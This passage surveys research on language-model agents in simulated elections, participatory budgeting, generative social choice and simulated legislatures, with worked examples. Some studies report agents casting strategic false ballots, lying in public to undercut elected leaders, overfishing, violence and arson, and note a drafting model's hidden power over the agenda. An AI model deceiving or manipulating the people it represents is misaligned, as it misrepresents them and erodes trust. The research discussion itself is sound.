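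Whether researchers should try to prevent strategic voting depends on what they are studying. To learn what a set of preferences implies under a given rule, they need sincere ballots. They can make strategic voting harder by having agents vote without knowing one another's positions, but this is difficult after a discussion, which is meant to let agents learn what the others think. If researchers want to forecast a real election, having every agent vote sincerely could mislead them, because some real voters abandon a favourite who can't win.

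*Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (2009) warned that strategic software agents may have a lot of computing power to search for false ballots that would get them a better result. A language model may lack the skill to use that power well, because finding such a ballot requires it to understand the voting rule, predict the count and compare the possible results.

### A benchmark without model results

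*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, published in June 2026, proposes a way to measure how well language models vote strategically. The test consists of 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options, divided equally among plurality, the Borda count, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland's rule. The language model plays one of the voters. Its prompt contains its true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order.

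An ordinary program, which the paper calls an oracle, tries every ballot the model could submit and records which ones would improve the result. With five options there are only 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals, so the answer is exact. In half of the elections, at least one false ballot would improve the result.

The model faces each election under four different instructions. One asks it to vote according to its true preferences, and another tells it to get the best winner it can. A third reminds it that honest voting matters for collective decisions. The last casts it as an expert in voting theory who has to find the best ballot. These are the main measures:

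- Discovery rate: how often the model finds a ballot that improves the result, when one exists.
- Optimal rate: how often it gets the best result available in those same elections.
- Near-miss rate: how often it submits a false ballot that gains nothing, although another would have worked.
- False-manipulation rate: how often it submits a false ballot when none could help.
- Invalid rate: how often it fails to produce a usable ballot.

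The paper also measures how many places the winner rises in the model's true ranking and how the change affects the other voters, since strategic voting does not always harm the group. When two agents who rank A first replace C with B in the high-street runoff, 14 of the 21 agents prefer the new winner.

The false-manipulation rate is hard to interpret because a careless copying error would look like an attempt at strategy. For the four rules that use rankings, any ballot that differs from the true ranking counts as false. Under plurality, this includes a ballot with the right first choice and two lower options swapped, even though the swap can't affect the count.

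So far the paper reports only reference values for simple voting programs:

| Voter | Discovery rate | Near-miss rate | False-manipulation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sincere | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random valid ballot | 22.0% | 70.8% | 92.8% |
| Oracle | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A model that found a helpful ballot in a fifth of the elections would thus do no better than chance. The chance rate also depends on the voting rule. In elections where some false ballot would improve the voter's outcome, a random ballot does so 29.9% of the time under instant runoff but only 12.8% under the Borda count.

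Learning can reverse that order. The paper cites an experiment in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically with limited information about the other voters. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and instant runoff was comparatively hard. The networks were not language models and did not read a description of the election, so their results can't replace the missing ones.

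The full study would collect 9,600 responses from four models. The paper contains none, and no one seems to have published language-model results on the benchmark since. How often such agents vote strategically and how often they succeed are therefore still unknown.

Even complete results would cover only a voter who acts alone and knows all the other ballots. An extension of the benchmark that tests groups would cover the two A-first agents in the runoff. With three options, the oracle would have to try 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of ballots, and it would count a pair as successful if at least one agent gained and neither lost. The extension wouldn't show whether two agents could arrange such a plan during a discussion, because the oracle only searches for ballots that would work.

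## Proportional rules and the representation of minorities

No plan for the high street is the first choice of more than eight of the 21 agents, so most agents lose their first choice whichever plan wins. A compromise makes the loss easier to bear, but only a decision with several parts, such as a budget that pays for many projects or a report that contains many statements, can give each group a share of the outcome. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) describes proportionality as the idea that each group of voters should influence the outcome roughly in proportion to its size.

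A vote can have several winners and still leave minorities with nothing. Most cities that let residents vote on projects fund the most popular one, then the next, until the money runs out. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities*, imagine a city of four districts whose residents vote only for projects in their own district. The most populous district wins the whole budget, and the 280,000 people in the other three get nothing. Many real cities avoid this by holding a separate vote in each district, but then cyclists or parents spread across the city can't combine their votes. A proportional rule finds such groups from the ballots, so nobody has to name them in advance.

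### A budget for ten agents

Suppose ten agents have €100,000 to spend on the high street. Six of them approve a cycle lane and a row of trees, which cost €50,000 each. The other four approve only delivery-van loading bays, which cost €40,000. If the projects with the most votes are funded first, the lane and the trees, with six votes each, use the whole budget and leave nothing for the loading bays.

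The method of equal shares, which Peters and colleagues introduced under the name Rule X, gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they voted for. The website *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* sets out the steps:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. Drop any project whose supporters can't pay for it with the money they have left.
3. Fund the remaining project with the most votes, and split its cost as equally as possible among its supporters. A supporter who can afford only half of a full payment counts as half a vote.
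4. Repeat from step 2 until no project is affordable.

Each of the ten agents starts with 10. The lane and the trees are tied, and suppose the tie-break favours the lane:

| Step | Each of the six | Each of the four | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | has 10 | has 10 | 100 |
| Fund the cycle lane (50) | pays 8.33, keeps 1.67 | pays nothing, keeps 10 | 50 |
| Drop the trees (50) | the six have only 10 between them | – | 50 |
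| Fund the loading bays (40) | keeps 1.67 | pays 10, keeps nothing | 10 |

The rule funds one of the majority's projects and the minority's only project. It chooses the loading bays over the trees even though the trees have more votes, and people who think a budget should please as many voters as possible will object. In step 3, the original version of the rule instead picks the project with the smallest individual payment. That favours cheap projects more strongly, but the result here is the same because 8.33 is less than 10.

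Peters and colleagues prove that their rule satisfies a condition called extended justified representation. The condition applies to any group of voters whose share of the budget, in proportion to the group's size, would pay for a set of projects that every member approves. At least one member must then approve at least as many funded projects as the set contains. The four van supporters' share is 40% of the budget, exactly the price of the loading bays, so funding by popularity violates the condition. According to *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026), equal shares is the only known rule for such budgets that satisfies the condition for approval ballots and that a computer can always calculate reasonably quickly.

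#### Phragmén's rule

The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed a related rule in the 1890s. *Phragmén's Voting Methods and Justified Representation* (Brill, Janson and colleagues, 2021) describes each winner as creating a load that is shared among the voters who approved it. At each step, the rule selects the option that keeps the largest load on any voter as small as possible.

The rule works as if each agent had a bank account, with all accounts starting empty and filling at the same speed. As soon as a project's supporters can jointly pay for it, the rule funds it and empties their accounts. The process stops when the next purchase would exceed the budget. If each of the ten agents receives 1 per minute, the six can afford the lane after 8.3 minutes and the four can afford the loading bays after 10. The trees would come next, at 16.7 minutes, but would take spending to 140, which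 is over the budget. The rule therefore funds the lane and the loading bays, the same result as under equal shares.

Phragmén's rule satisfies only a weaker form of the representation condition, and it can leave most of the budget unspent. In an example from Peters and colleagues, 100 voters have $200, all of them approve a $200 project, and one also approves a $1 project. That voter has $1 before the group has $200, so the rule buys the small project first, and the remaining $199 can't pay for the large one. Unlike equal shares, however, Phragmén's rule never drops a project when the budget grows.

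### When minority agents drift

Now suppose that during the discussion some of the four van supporters switch to approving the lane and the trees instead. The loading bays need all four shares of 10, so losing even one supporter makes them unaffordable.

Equal shares then leaves half of the budget unspent, because the majority can't afford the trees either. Organisers usually deal with leftover money by calculating the result as if the budget were larger. Here the researchers could raise every agent's share until the next purchase would cost more than the real 100:

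| Agents who drift | Funded with shares of 10 | Funded after raising the shares |
|---|---|---|
| None | lane, loading bays | lane, loading bays |
| One | lane | lane, loading bays (at 13.33 each) |
| Two | lane | lane, trees (at 12.50 each) |

With one defector, the three remaining supporters can afford the loading bays before the other seven can afford the trees. With two defectors, the majority can afford the trees first, and the result is the same as under funding by popularity. Phragmén's rule also gives the results in the last column.

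Both rules worked correctly. The two remaining supporters make up a fifth of the electorate and are entitled to a fifth of the money, which isn't enough to pay for the loading bays. The representation condition applies to the ballots, which no longer show that four personas needed somewhere to unload. A proportional rule therefore can't protect views that are missing from the ballots. Losing two of the four agents isn't an extreme assumption, since a similar share changed sides in Jang and colleagues' open discussions.

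To see how much a minority lost through the discussion, researchers can count the ballots from before and after it under the same proportional rule. If the loading bays win the first count but not the second, researchers should look for the argument that changed the two agents' minds. If they can't find one, the loss is probably a case of artificial consensus.

### Human and simulated outcomes in Aarau

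Aarau used the method of equal shares to count its participatory budgeting vote, and Majumdar and colleagues compared what people and agents would fund there. They ran 363 simulated elections: 135 based on the actual vote, 207 on the preliminary survey, and 21 on US presidential elections. All 363 are reruns of five sets of human ballots with different models, personal details, ballot formats and voting rules.

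For the two Aarau datasets, the researchers counted the human and simulated ballots by popularity, by the method of equal shares and by Phragmén's rule. As with individual ballots, they scored the results by matching pairs, here made up of one winning and one losing project.

Although the agents predicted individual ballots poorly, their group results under the two proportional rules matched the actual results by an average of 69.9%. Majumdar and colleagues report that this is 31.6% higher than the match under the popularity rule, but they do not make clear whether such differences are relative or in percentage points.

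Part of the advantage of equal shares comes from funding more projects. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) reports that equal shares funded 17 projects in Aarau, ten more than the popularity rule would have. By a rough calculation, 17 winners chosen at random from 33 would reproduce about 26% of the pairs, while seven would reproduce only about 17%. Majumdar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only the seven most popular equal-shares winners. The advantage fell to 22.8% but remained statistically significant.

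This control does not remove the effect of price. Under equal shares, the percentage of voters who support a project must be at least the percentage of the budget it costs. Aarau had 50,000 francs to spend, so a 500-franc project called "Ways of remembering" needed support from 1% of voters, while a 25,000-franc water playground needed half. Almost any plausible set of ballots would give the cheaper project enough votes. Majumdar and colleagues found that about 83% of the winners under equal shares stayed the same when they removed 80% of the human voters at random, and they give much the same explanation for the rule's stability. Project costs may therefore explain much of the 69.9% agreement. Running equal shares on random ballots would show how much they explain.

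### How wrong ballots can give the right result

The outcome under voting rules of this kind doesn't depend on who cast which ballot. If one of the six lane supporters and one of the four van supporters swapped ballots, there would be two errors in an agent-by-agent comparison, but every count would stay the same. Even if all ten ballots were assigned to the wrong people, the outcome could be unchanged. Small errors can also leave the outcome unchanged when a project wins by more votes than the agents got wrong.

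Whether errors cancel depends on how many go each way. Suppose the minority makes up a share m of the people. Each minority agent votes with the majority with probability a, and each majority agent votes with the minority with probability b. On average,

minority's share of the ballots = m × (1 − a) + (1 − m) × b

With a minority of 40%, the errors cancel if a is 30% and b is 20%, because 12% of all ballots move in each direction. If both probabilities are 25%, the minority's share rises to 45%, because the majority has more agents who can make a mistake. If half of the minority drifts and no majority agent drifts the other way, the minority's share falls to 20%, as it did with two defectors out of four.

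As in simulated polls, adding agents doesn't remove errors they all share, such as a bias toward the model's default opinion or the effect of list order that Yang and colleagues observed.

Simulated votes whose totals match the real ones are good enough for predicting what a town will fund. But an agent that votes on behalf of a particular person needs to get that person's vote right, because two agents' opposite mistakes can cancel out in the total and still misrepresent both people.

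### Agents for people who might not vote

Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether agents could make up for low turnout. They used surveys of 252 people who voted in Aarau, taken before and after the vote, to identify those likely to abstain in future. Of these voters, 126 showed little engagement, 115 had weak digital skills and 106 had little trust in institutions, with some overlap.

The researchers removed some or all of one group's ballots, counted again, and then put agents in the missing voters' place. They measured the improvement as

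recovery = (match with agents − match without agents) ÷ (1 − match without agents)

where "match" means agreement with the result when everyone votes. If the missing ballots reduce the match to 80% and the agents bring it back to 90%, the agents have recovered half of the loss.

When GPT-3.5 agents replaced 94 of the 126 less engaged voters under the method of equal shares, they recovered up to 50% more than agents that replaced randomly chosen voters. The figure was about 40% for people with weak digital skills and 25% for people with little trust. Recovery was 7.5% higher under the proportional rules than under the popularity rule, or 6.7% higher when the rules selected equal numbers of winners. Replacing people who showed no signs of being likely to abstain worked no better than replacing people at random.

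The gains are small when counted in projects. The agents beat random replacement by an average of 0.71 projects under equal shares and 0.47 under the popularity rule. In the survey with five projects, removing the likely abstainers didn't change the result under equal shares, so the agents had nothing to recover.

The people treated as abstainers in this test also differ from typical abstainers, because all of them voted and filled in two questionnaires. The researchers needed their ballots to know the full result and their survey answers to write the personas. Leaving out people's stated project preferences reduced the agents' accuracy more than leaving out any other information. An agent for someone who ignores both the survey and the vote would have to rely on demographics. Majumdar and colleagues say they don't advocate replacing people who choose not to vote.

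### Drafting the options as well

Equal shares can protect a minority only if somebody has put its project on the ballot. The high-street ballot, for example, did not include the delivery driver's condition about unloading.

Generative social choice removes the fixed list. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, have participants describe their views in their own words. A language model drafts statements and predicts how highly each participant would rate them, and a voting rule chooses a slate, a short set of statements that represents groups according to their size. For 100 participants and five statements, it works like this:

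1. The model drafts statements for clusters of participants with similar views.
2. The rule looks at each draft's 20th-highest predicted rating, and picks the draft for which this is highest.
3. It matches that statement to the 20 people predicted to like it most, and sets them aside.
4. It repeats the process with the remaining 80 people, until the slate has five statements.

For a later version of the paper, the researchers tested this on abortion in August 2024, with GPT-4o and 100 US residents. Three of the five resulting statements were clearly pro-choice, one was clearly pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A fresh sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that made the ratings highest, and 84 people had rated their assigned statement as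 capturing their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". For a slate that GPT-4o wrote in one step from everyone's answers, the figure was 78. The voting rule therefore improved the result, though the model also did well without it.

#### The 2025 guarantee

In the original method, every statement takes one place on the slate, whatever its length. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, instead limit the slate's total number of words and give each group space according to its size. If n people share a slate of B words, a statement of c words needs c × n ÷ B supporters. On a 100-word slate for 50 people, ten people can claim 20 words.

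The guarantee is a form of balanced justified representation. Each person is matched to one statement on the slate, with longer statements matched to more people. The guarantee is violated if, for some rating level θ, there is a group large enough to claim a statement that isn't on the slate, and every member would rate that statement at θ or higher but is matched to one they rate below θ.

This holds exactly if the model predicts and drafts perfectly. Boehmer and colleagues also prove what remains when it makes mistakes:

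- β is the largest error in any predicted rating.
- δ is the number of rating levels by which a drafted statement may fall short of the level requested.
- γ is the share of the achievable number of supporters that a draft is sure to win.
- μ allows for the model's habit of writing less than the word limit permits. It is 1 if the model makes full use of the limit.

A group now has a guaranteed claim only if it is 1 ÷ (γ × μ) times as large as before and its members rate their own statements more than 2β + δ levels below θ.

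Suppose drafting is perfect, ratings run from 1 to 6, and no prediction is off by more than one level. Then at most nine of the 50 people can rate a 20-word statement that was left out at 6 while being matched to one they rate below 4. If drafts attract only half the supporters they could, this limit rises to 19.

The prediction error counts twice because the model can underrate one statement and overrate another. The rule works down from the highest rating level, so if the model predicts a 5 for a statement that people would rate at 6, the rule passes over it at level 6. At level 5, the rule may then give the same people a different statement that they would rate only at 4 but for which the model also predicts a 5. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other procedure can guarantee a smaller loss of rating levels from the same predictions.

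The guarantee depends on the worst prediction, not the average one. With GPT-4o, Fish and colleagues measured an average error of 0.93 on a seven-level scale, which is encouraging, but some individual errors must have been larger. On a six-level scale, a single error of three levels makes the guarantee about ratings meaningless, because 2β is then 6 and two ratings can differ by at most 5. In simulations with artificial preferences, the procedure did much better than its worst case.

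#### A test on reviews and town proposals

Boehmer and colleagues tested a working version, called PROSE, on patients' reviews of birth control and obesity drugs and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The drug datasets had 80 people each and the town dataset had 41. The slates were limited to about 160 words. They compared PROSE with a single GPT-4o prompt containing everyone's text, and with a method that sorted people into clusters and wrote one statement for each cluster.

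| Dataset | Average rating, 1 to 6 (PROSE / single prompt / clusters) | Statements that violated the guarantee (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 / 2.76 / 3.14 | 19% / 65% / 30% |
| Birth control, extreme and middle ratings only | 3.87 / 3.10 / 3.28 | 14% / 36% / 23% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 / 2.75 / 3.02 | 10% / 39% / 17% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 / 3.06 / 2.79 | 5% / 13% / 37% |

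For the last column, the researchers took 100 statements that PROSE had generated while running and checked how many of them a sufficiently large group would have been entitled to. PROSE did best throughout.

The ratings, however, came from GPT-4o rather than from patients or residents, using a different and more elaborate prompt than the one in PROSE. Boehmer and colleagues report that the two prompts' ratings correlated only weakly, although both were meant to predict the same preferences. At least one set of ratings must therefore have been wrong fairly often, and nobody knows which. If the second prompt's ratings were accurate, the results show that PROSE represents people well.

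#### What if the predictions are wrong?

Predictions may be worst on contested topics, where representation matters most. People who share a party or a religion may still disagree about an exception or a condition, and a model that predicts the typical view will miss those who hold an unusual one. The abortion pilot is some evidence against this, because its average error was modest on a very divisive subject. But its participants had spent a median of 26 minutes explaining their views and had also rated example statements, which gave the model much more information than a persona of five demographic facts would.

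The guarantee partly addresses the problem of wrong predictions. It weakens gradually as the errors grow, and organisers can run the procedure without knowing their size in advance. Fish and colleagues also propose a check called "trust, but verify", in which participants vote on the finished slate and on statements that other participants wrote. The organisers adopt the slate only if none of those statements has enough support to violate the guarantee. Wrong predictions could still produce a bad slate, but the organisers would see this from the participants' votes.

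Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, are more worried about the drafting. The method assumes that the model writes the statement with the most support. If it doesn't, the model gains hidden power over the agenda, because nobody can see which compromises it never drafted. The vote proposed by Fish and colleagues limits this power only partly, because it can expose a missing compromise only if a participant has written it down. Blair and Larson's alternative scores each possible next word by how well it suits each participant, and chooses among complete statements by a fairness rule. This makes the choice easier to inspect, but it still relies on a language model to represent each person.

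The check also needs real voters, because in a simulation the agents themselves would have to approve the slate. If they run on the same model that predicted their ratings, they may well confirm its mistakes.

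## Simulated legislatures and elected leaders

The simulations described so far end with the vote. Real voters live with the result and vote again a few years later. Some researchers therefore have agents elect a leader or a legislature, let the winners govern, and keep the simulation running.

Suppose the high-street agents elect a mayor every year. Candidates now write platforms, so a persuasive platform can beat a better plan. If the winner closes the street and the café loses customers, the café owner's agent enters the next election with less money and remembers who was responsible. Repeated elections let voters correct mistakes, but they also let errors build up, because an agent's vote that misrepresents its persona this year can change everyone's circumstances next year.

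### A parliament with three settings

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a society of 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a news outlet and a mediator. Each run lasted ten legislative sessions. The personas had traumas, hidden agendas, trigger words and core beliefs such as "Power is the only currency that matters". The agents faced a 40% budget shortfall in the fourth session and a water shortage in the ninth, with rumours that a council member was diverting supplies to allies.

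The researchers could change three settings:

- Electoral system: first-past-the-post, or proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes.
- Charter: a few weakly enforced rules, or a charter that added principles to the prompts of the legislators and the prime minister, such as putting public welfare first and including minorities.
- Discussion: free debate, or a mediator (GPT-4o) that summarised the arguments and proposed compromises.

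These settings allow eight combinations, but the published results cover only three:

| | Minimal charter, free debate | Principled charter, free debate | Principled charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral system | First-past-the-post | First-past-the-post | First-past-the-post |
| Power-Preservation Index (lower is better) | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Change in citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
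| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The charter halved the index, and the mediator halved it again. These differences are large compared with the variation between runs, but Srinivasan and Patapati say only that the number of runs was small. They also report that the mediated system enacted more than four times as many policies as free debate. Most of that increase came with the charter, since free debate with the charter produced six policies.

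All three combinations used first-past-the-post, so the effect of the electoral system can't be separated from the rest. The results also don't show what a mediator would achieve without the charter.

The index is open to question because a program calculates it by searching speeches, bills and media reports for language about actions such as bypassing the legislature or suppressing the opposition. Legislators prompted to include minorities will probably use less of this language, whether or not they would govern differently. The rise in citizen welfare suggests that more than vocabulary changed. However, Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, points out that the elections in this simulation have no executable consequences, so it is hard to know how much the welfare figure reflects the policies' effects.

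### Electing someone to manage a lake

Fishing gives a clearer measure of success, because a lake either runs out of fish or doesn't. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, built a simulation called AgentElect in which eight agents share a lake that can hold 100 units of fish. Each cycle works like this:

1. Four candidates write agendas for managing the lake.
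2. The other four agents each vote for one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes leads for that cycle.
3. Every agent privately decides how much to catch.
4. The leader, who alone sees what each agent caught, writes a report, and the group discusses it.
5. The remaining stock grows by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the limit of 100.

The game lasts at most six cycles and ends early if fewer than about 5 units remain. The most that each agent can take while still letting the lake refill is

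sustainable catch = (stock × growth factor − 100) ÷ (number of agents × growth factor)

With a full lake and a growth factor of 2, this is 100 ÷ 16, or 6.25 units. The voters have neutral personas. The candidates differ in how much they value other people's gains. Altruistic candidates put others first, prosocial ones want everyone to do well, individualistic ones care about themselves, and competitive ones also want others to do worse.

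Faulkner and colleagues compared groups that held elections with leaderless groups and with groups that had one permanent leader. They ran 640 simulations, ten for each combination of model, group and honesty instruction. They report that, compared with having no leader, elected leadership raised welfare (the group's total catch) by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6%. A simple average of the published results gives smaller gains, with catch rising from 120 to 172 units of fish (43%) and survival time from 3.0 to 4.7 cycles (58%).

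The gains also varied greatly between models. Each cell below shows the total catch and the number of cycles survived:

| Set-up | No leader | Elected leader | Permanent prosocial leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 118 / 1.9 | 179 / 4.5 | 221 / 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 153 / 3.5 | 178 / 5.4 | 173 / 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1, agents may lie in public | 127 / 3.4 | 133 / 3.3 | 166 / 5.0 |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents | 100 / 1.0 | 161 / 5.6 | 173 / 6.0 |
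| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 114 / 5.9 | 213 / 5.7 | 224 / 6.0 |

Leaderless Gemini agents hardly ever exhausted the lake, but they caught only about half as much as groups with elections, so leadership in these groups seems to have corrected excessive caution rather than overfishing. With GPT-4.1, the benefit of leadership almost disappeared in groups of eight when agents could lie, which is a serious weakness in a system that relies on campaign promises and the leader's own reports.

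#### What the voting adds

Permanent prosocial leaders sustained the lake's fish stock longer than elected leaders in every set-up, and produced a larger catch in seven of eight. Elections did better than permanent leadership on average only because the average for permanent leaders includes competitive ones, whose groups usually exhausted the lake in the first cycle. Voters mostly chose prosocial or altruistic candidates and seldom competitive ones, so the advantage of elections here was keeping bad leaders out of office, as Faulkner and colleagues also argue.

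The comparison with leaderless groups does not isolate the effect of voting, because groups with elections also have written agendas, a report on everyone's catch, and four members with distinct personalities. Some of those members do harm even when they lose the election. In GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate caught about 11.5 units per cycle, nearly twice the sustainable amount.

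Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, warns that researchers who change roles, debate, voting and memory together can't tell which change caused an improvement. Han's remedy is to keep the whole procedure but break the one signal that is supposed to make it work. In AgentElect, that would mean keeping the candidates, agendas and reports but replacing the ballots with random ones:

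value of voting = result with real ballots − result with random ballots

Faulkner and colleagues did not run this control. Voters who reliably avoid competitive candidates would probably do better than a lottery, but how much better is unknown.

The best type of leader may also depend on the game. Faulkner and colleagues mention an earlier simulation, Port of Mars, in which less altruistic leaders were generally better at keeping a colony alive, perhaps because they were better at pressing others to contribute.

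### When the vote is binding

AgentElect's leaders can only persuade, since each agent still decides its own catch. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to seize everything left in a shared pool, and presents this design as the first of its kind. Rehm instead lets all the agents make binding laws. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish per round to survive. They write laws as short computer programs, preview the effects and vote, and the simulation enforces whatever passes. A law can limit catches, redistribute fish or expel a member.

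Each condition had 40 runs, five for each of eight models. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of groups that lasted to the end without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%. This increase is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the six comparisons Rehm made. When the lake could not feed everyone, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. The agents often proposed expelling members to save the rest, then voted the proposals down. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised the share to 15%, though this increase may also be due to chance.

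Rehm then put one expulsion law to a vote in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later round, so that the preview showed no one being expelled. Showing voters the full program did not eliminate the difference. Most of them mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had evidently understood the law. A detail of presentation can therefore decide whether an agent is expelled, just as the order of options on a ballot can decide a vote.

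### Electing a tax planner

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, simulated workers who choose how many hours to work and a planner that sets income-tax rates. The tax goes back to the workers in equal shares:

income after tax = earnings − tax + (total tax ÷ number of workers)

In the democratic version, candidates for planner publish their reasoning and a tax schedule each year, and the workers elect one of the candidates by majority. In one sample platform, the candidate explains that the proposed rates would protect their own business "while sounding fair to the median voter".

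In one of two runs with elections that Karten and colleagues describe, two workers in a society of three kept electing each other as planner. Their utility, the simulation's measure of well-being, stayed around 8,000, and the third worker's was about 25% lower. The researchers call this a textbook "tyranny of the masses".

The tax rules make that interpretation doubtful. Everyone pays the same rate on the same slice of income, so the lowest earner never pays more than the average tax and gets the average back. As long as rates stay between 0% and 100% and nobody changes their hours, a majority can decline to redistribute but can't take money from the poorest worker. Suppose two workers earn 80 each and the third earns 60. With no tax, the third earns 25% less than the others. A 30% tax on earnings above 60 would collect 6 from each of the other two and return 4 to everyone, leaving incomes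 of 78, 78 and 64.

The third worker could also have been a high earner who lost money to the other two, or could have had lower utility for reasons unrelated to the election, since long hours and dissatisfaction with taxes both reduce utility. Running the same three workers under an unelected planner would have shown how much the majority lowered the third worker's utility. Without that comparison, the run shows that two agents can form a lasting majority, but not that they exploited anyone.

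The other run had 100 workers, who changed their leader almost every year. Welfare jumped when a planner found a good tax schedule and drifted when one chose badly. Karten and colleagues conclude that elections can do better than a fixed schedule because more policies are tried. They also write that turnover stabilises long-run outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with those jumps. The turnover might reflect dissatisfaction or just inconsistent voting by a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating one election with the platforms in a different order would help distinguish the two.

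A single run of each kind can't show how often either pattern occurs. The runs also differed in both the number of workers and the utility calculation, so they don't establish that small electorates produce fixed majorities and large ones produce turnover.

### The same constitution with different models

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave five groups of ten agents the same town, roles and rules for 15 days. Proposals with 70% approval could change the rules, move resources or remove an agent. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents all survived and committed no crimes. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents made proposals but never voted, and also died out. The Gemini 3 Flash agents all survived, amid constant violence and arson. Akkil and colleagues report one run for each group in detail and state that repeat runs went much the same way.

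Even the Claude group is a doubtful model of democracy. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favour. The researchers' scale treats anything above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping. The near-unanimity may reflect careful discussion of each proposal, but it could also be artificial consensus among ten copies of one model.

S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, put more weight on institutions. Their agents played bodies such as a treasury and a parliament under three stylised regimes, and another model looked for corruption and other abuses in the transcripts. They conclude that the regime mattered more than the model, except for models that failed almost everywhere. These are the shares of runs with at least one failure for the two models outside the Qwen family:

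| | "Socialist" | "Federal" | "Communist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 80% | 40% |

Both models did best when authority was distributed and oversight was collective, but each did worst under a different regime. The four Qwen models failed in at least 70% of runs under every regime. Judging by the percentages, each rate comes from only about ten runs. With ten runs, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 points either way, so even the gap between 40% and 80% could be chance.

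### Comparing the agents with people

These studies show that rules and prompts can greatly change how groups of agents behave. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that rules can do this even when preferences, payoffs and identities stay fixed. Democracy-in-Silico and AgentElect don't isolate the effect of rules, because Democracy-in-Silico's principled charter tells legislators what to value, and AgentElect's groups with elections have different members from its leaderless groups.

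The evidence about human institutions is much weaker, because none of the three election studies compares its agents with people. S P and Kumaraguru warn against reading their results as a ranking of real regimes, and the same caution applies to a simulated parliament of traumatised legislators. Researchers could fairly easily run the lake game with human players, with and without elections, to check whether people also reject competitive candidates and whether they follow the leader they elect.

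*Digital Pantheon* (2026) describes POLCA, a simulation of coalition talks. Researchers compared its agreements with real ones, but they checked only the final terms, not the negotiation that led to them. The paper also describes PoliCon, a benchmark built from 2,225 European Parliament records, on which models leaned towards the positions of dominant parties unless researchers steered them. Agents with that bias would make small parties look weaker than they are. This would particularly distort a comparison of first-past-the-post with proportional representation, which gives small parties more seats and often makes larger ones negotiate with them.

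## Whether a simulated public can stand in for a real one

A town council could simulate a debate among six agents about closing its high street, then use the transcript to find arguments councillors hadn't thought of, practise for a public meeting, or estimate what residents would conclude if they talked the matter through. It could also close the street because the agents voted to, without consulting residents. The simulation may be good enough for finding arguments but useless for making the decision.

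### What each use requires

The uses in this table run roughly from the least demanding to the most:

| Use | What the simulation has to get right | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding arguments | The range of points residents would raise | Interview residents and look for points the agents missed |
| Rehearsing a meeting | How participants react to the person running it | Compare with recordings of real meetings |
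| Comparing voting rules | Ballots that follow from the preferences researchers supplied | Count the ballots that depart from those preferences |
| Forecasting what a public would conclude | Opinions at the start, and how discussion changes them | Predict real deliberations before they happen |
| Deciding in people's place | Each person's own vote, including on new questions | Compare with the person's real votes, and ask whether they agreed to be represented |

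People can judge an argument without trusting the agent that made it. If an agent suggests that vans could unload before ten, the council can ask the drivers whether that would work, even if the agent resembles no real person. It is harder to notice an argument that no agent has made. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which simulated focus groups soon ran short of new opinions and kept repeating the same ones, so running a hundred more sessions may add little.

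Some unrealistic behaviour is acceptable in a rehearsal, because the people rehearsing already know what they want to achieve. An emergency planner in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) explained that the policy of protecting life would stay the same, and that the team was looking for better ways to carry it out. This reason does not apply to a council that has yet to decide whether quiet matters more than trade.

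A comparison of voting rules can easily become a forecast. *Simulating Open Democracy*, a project presented at a conference in April 2026, uses synthetic citizens to test how institutional rules affect consensus, and offers policymakers a "predictive tool". To serve as one, a simulation has to do more than reproduce people's preferences accurately.

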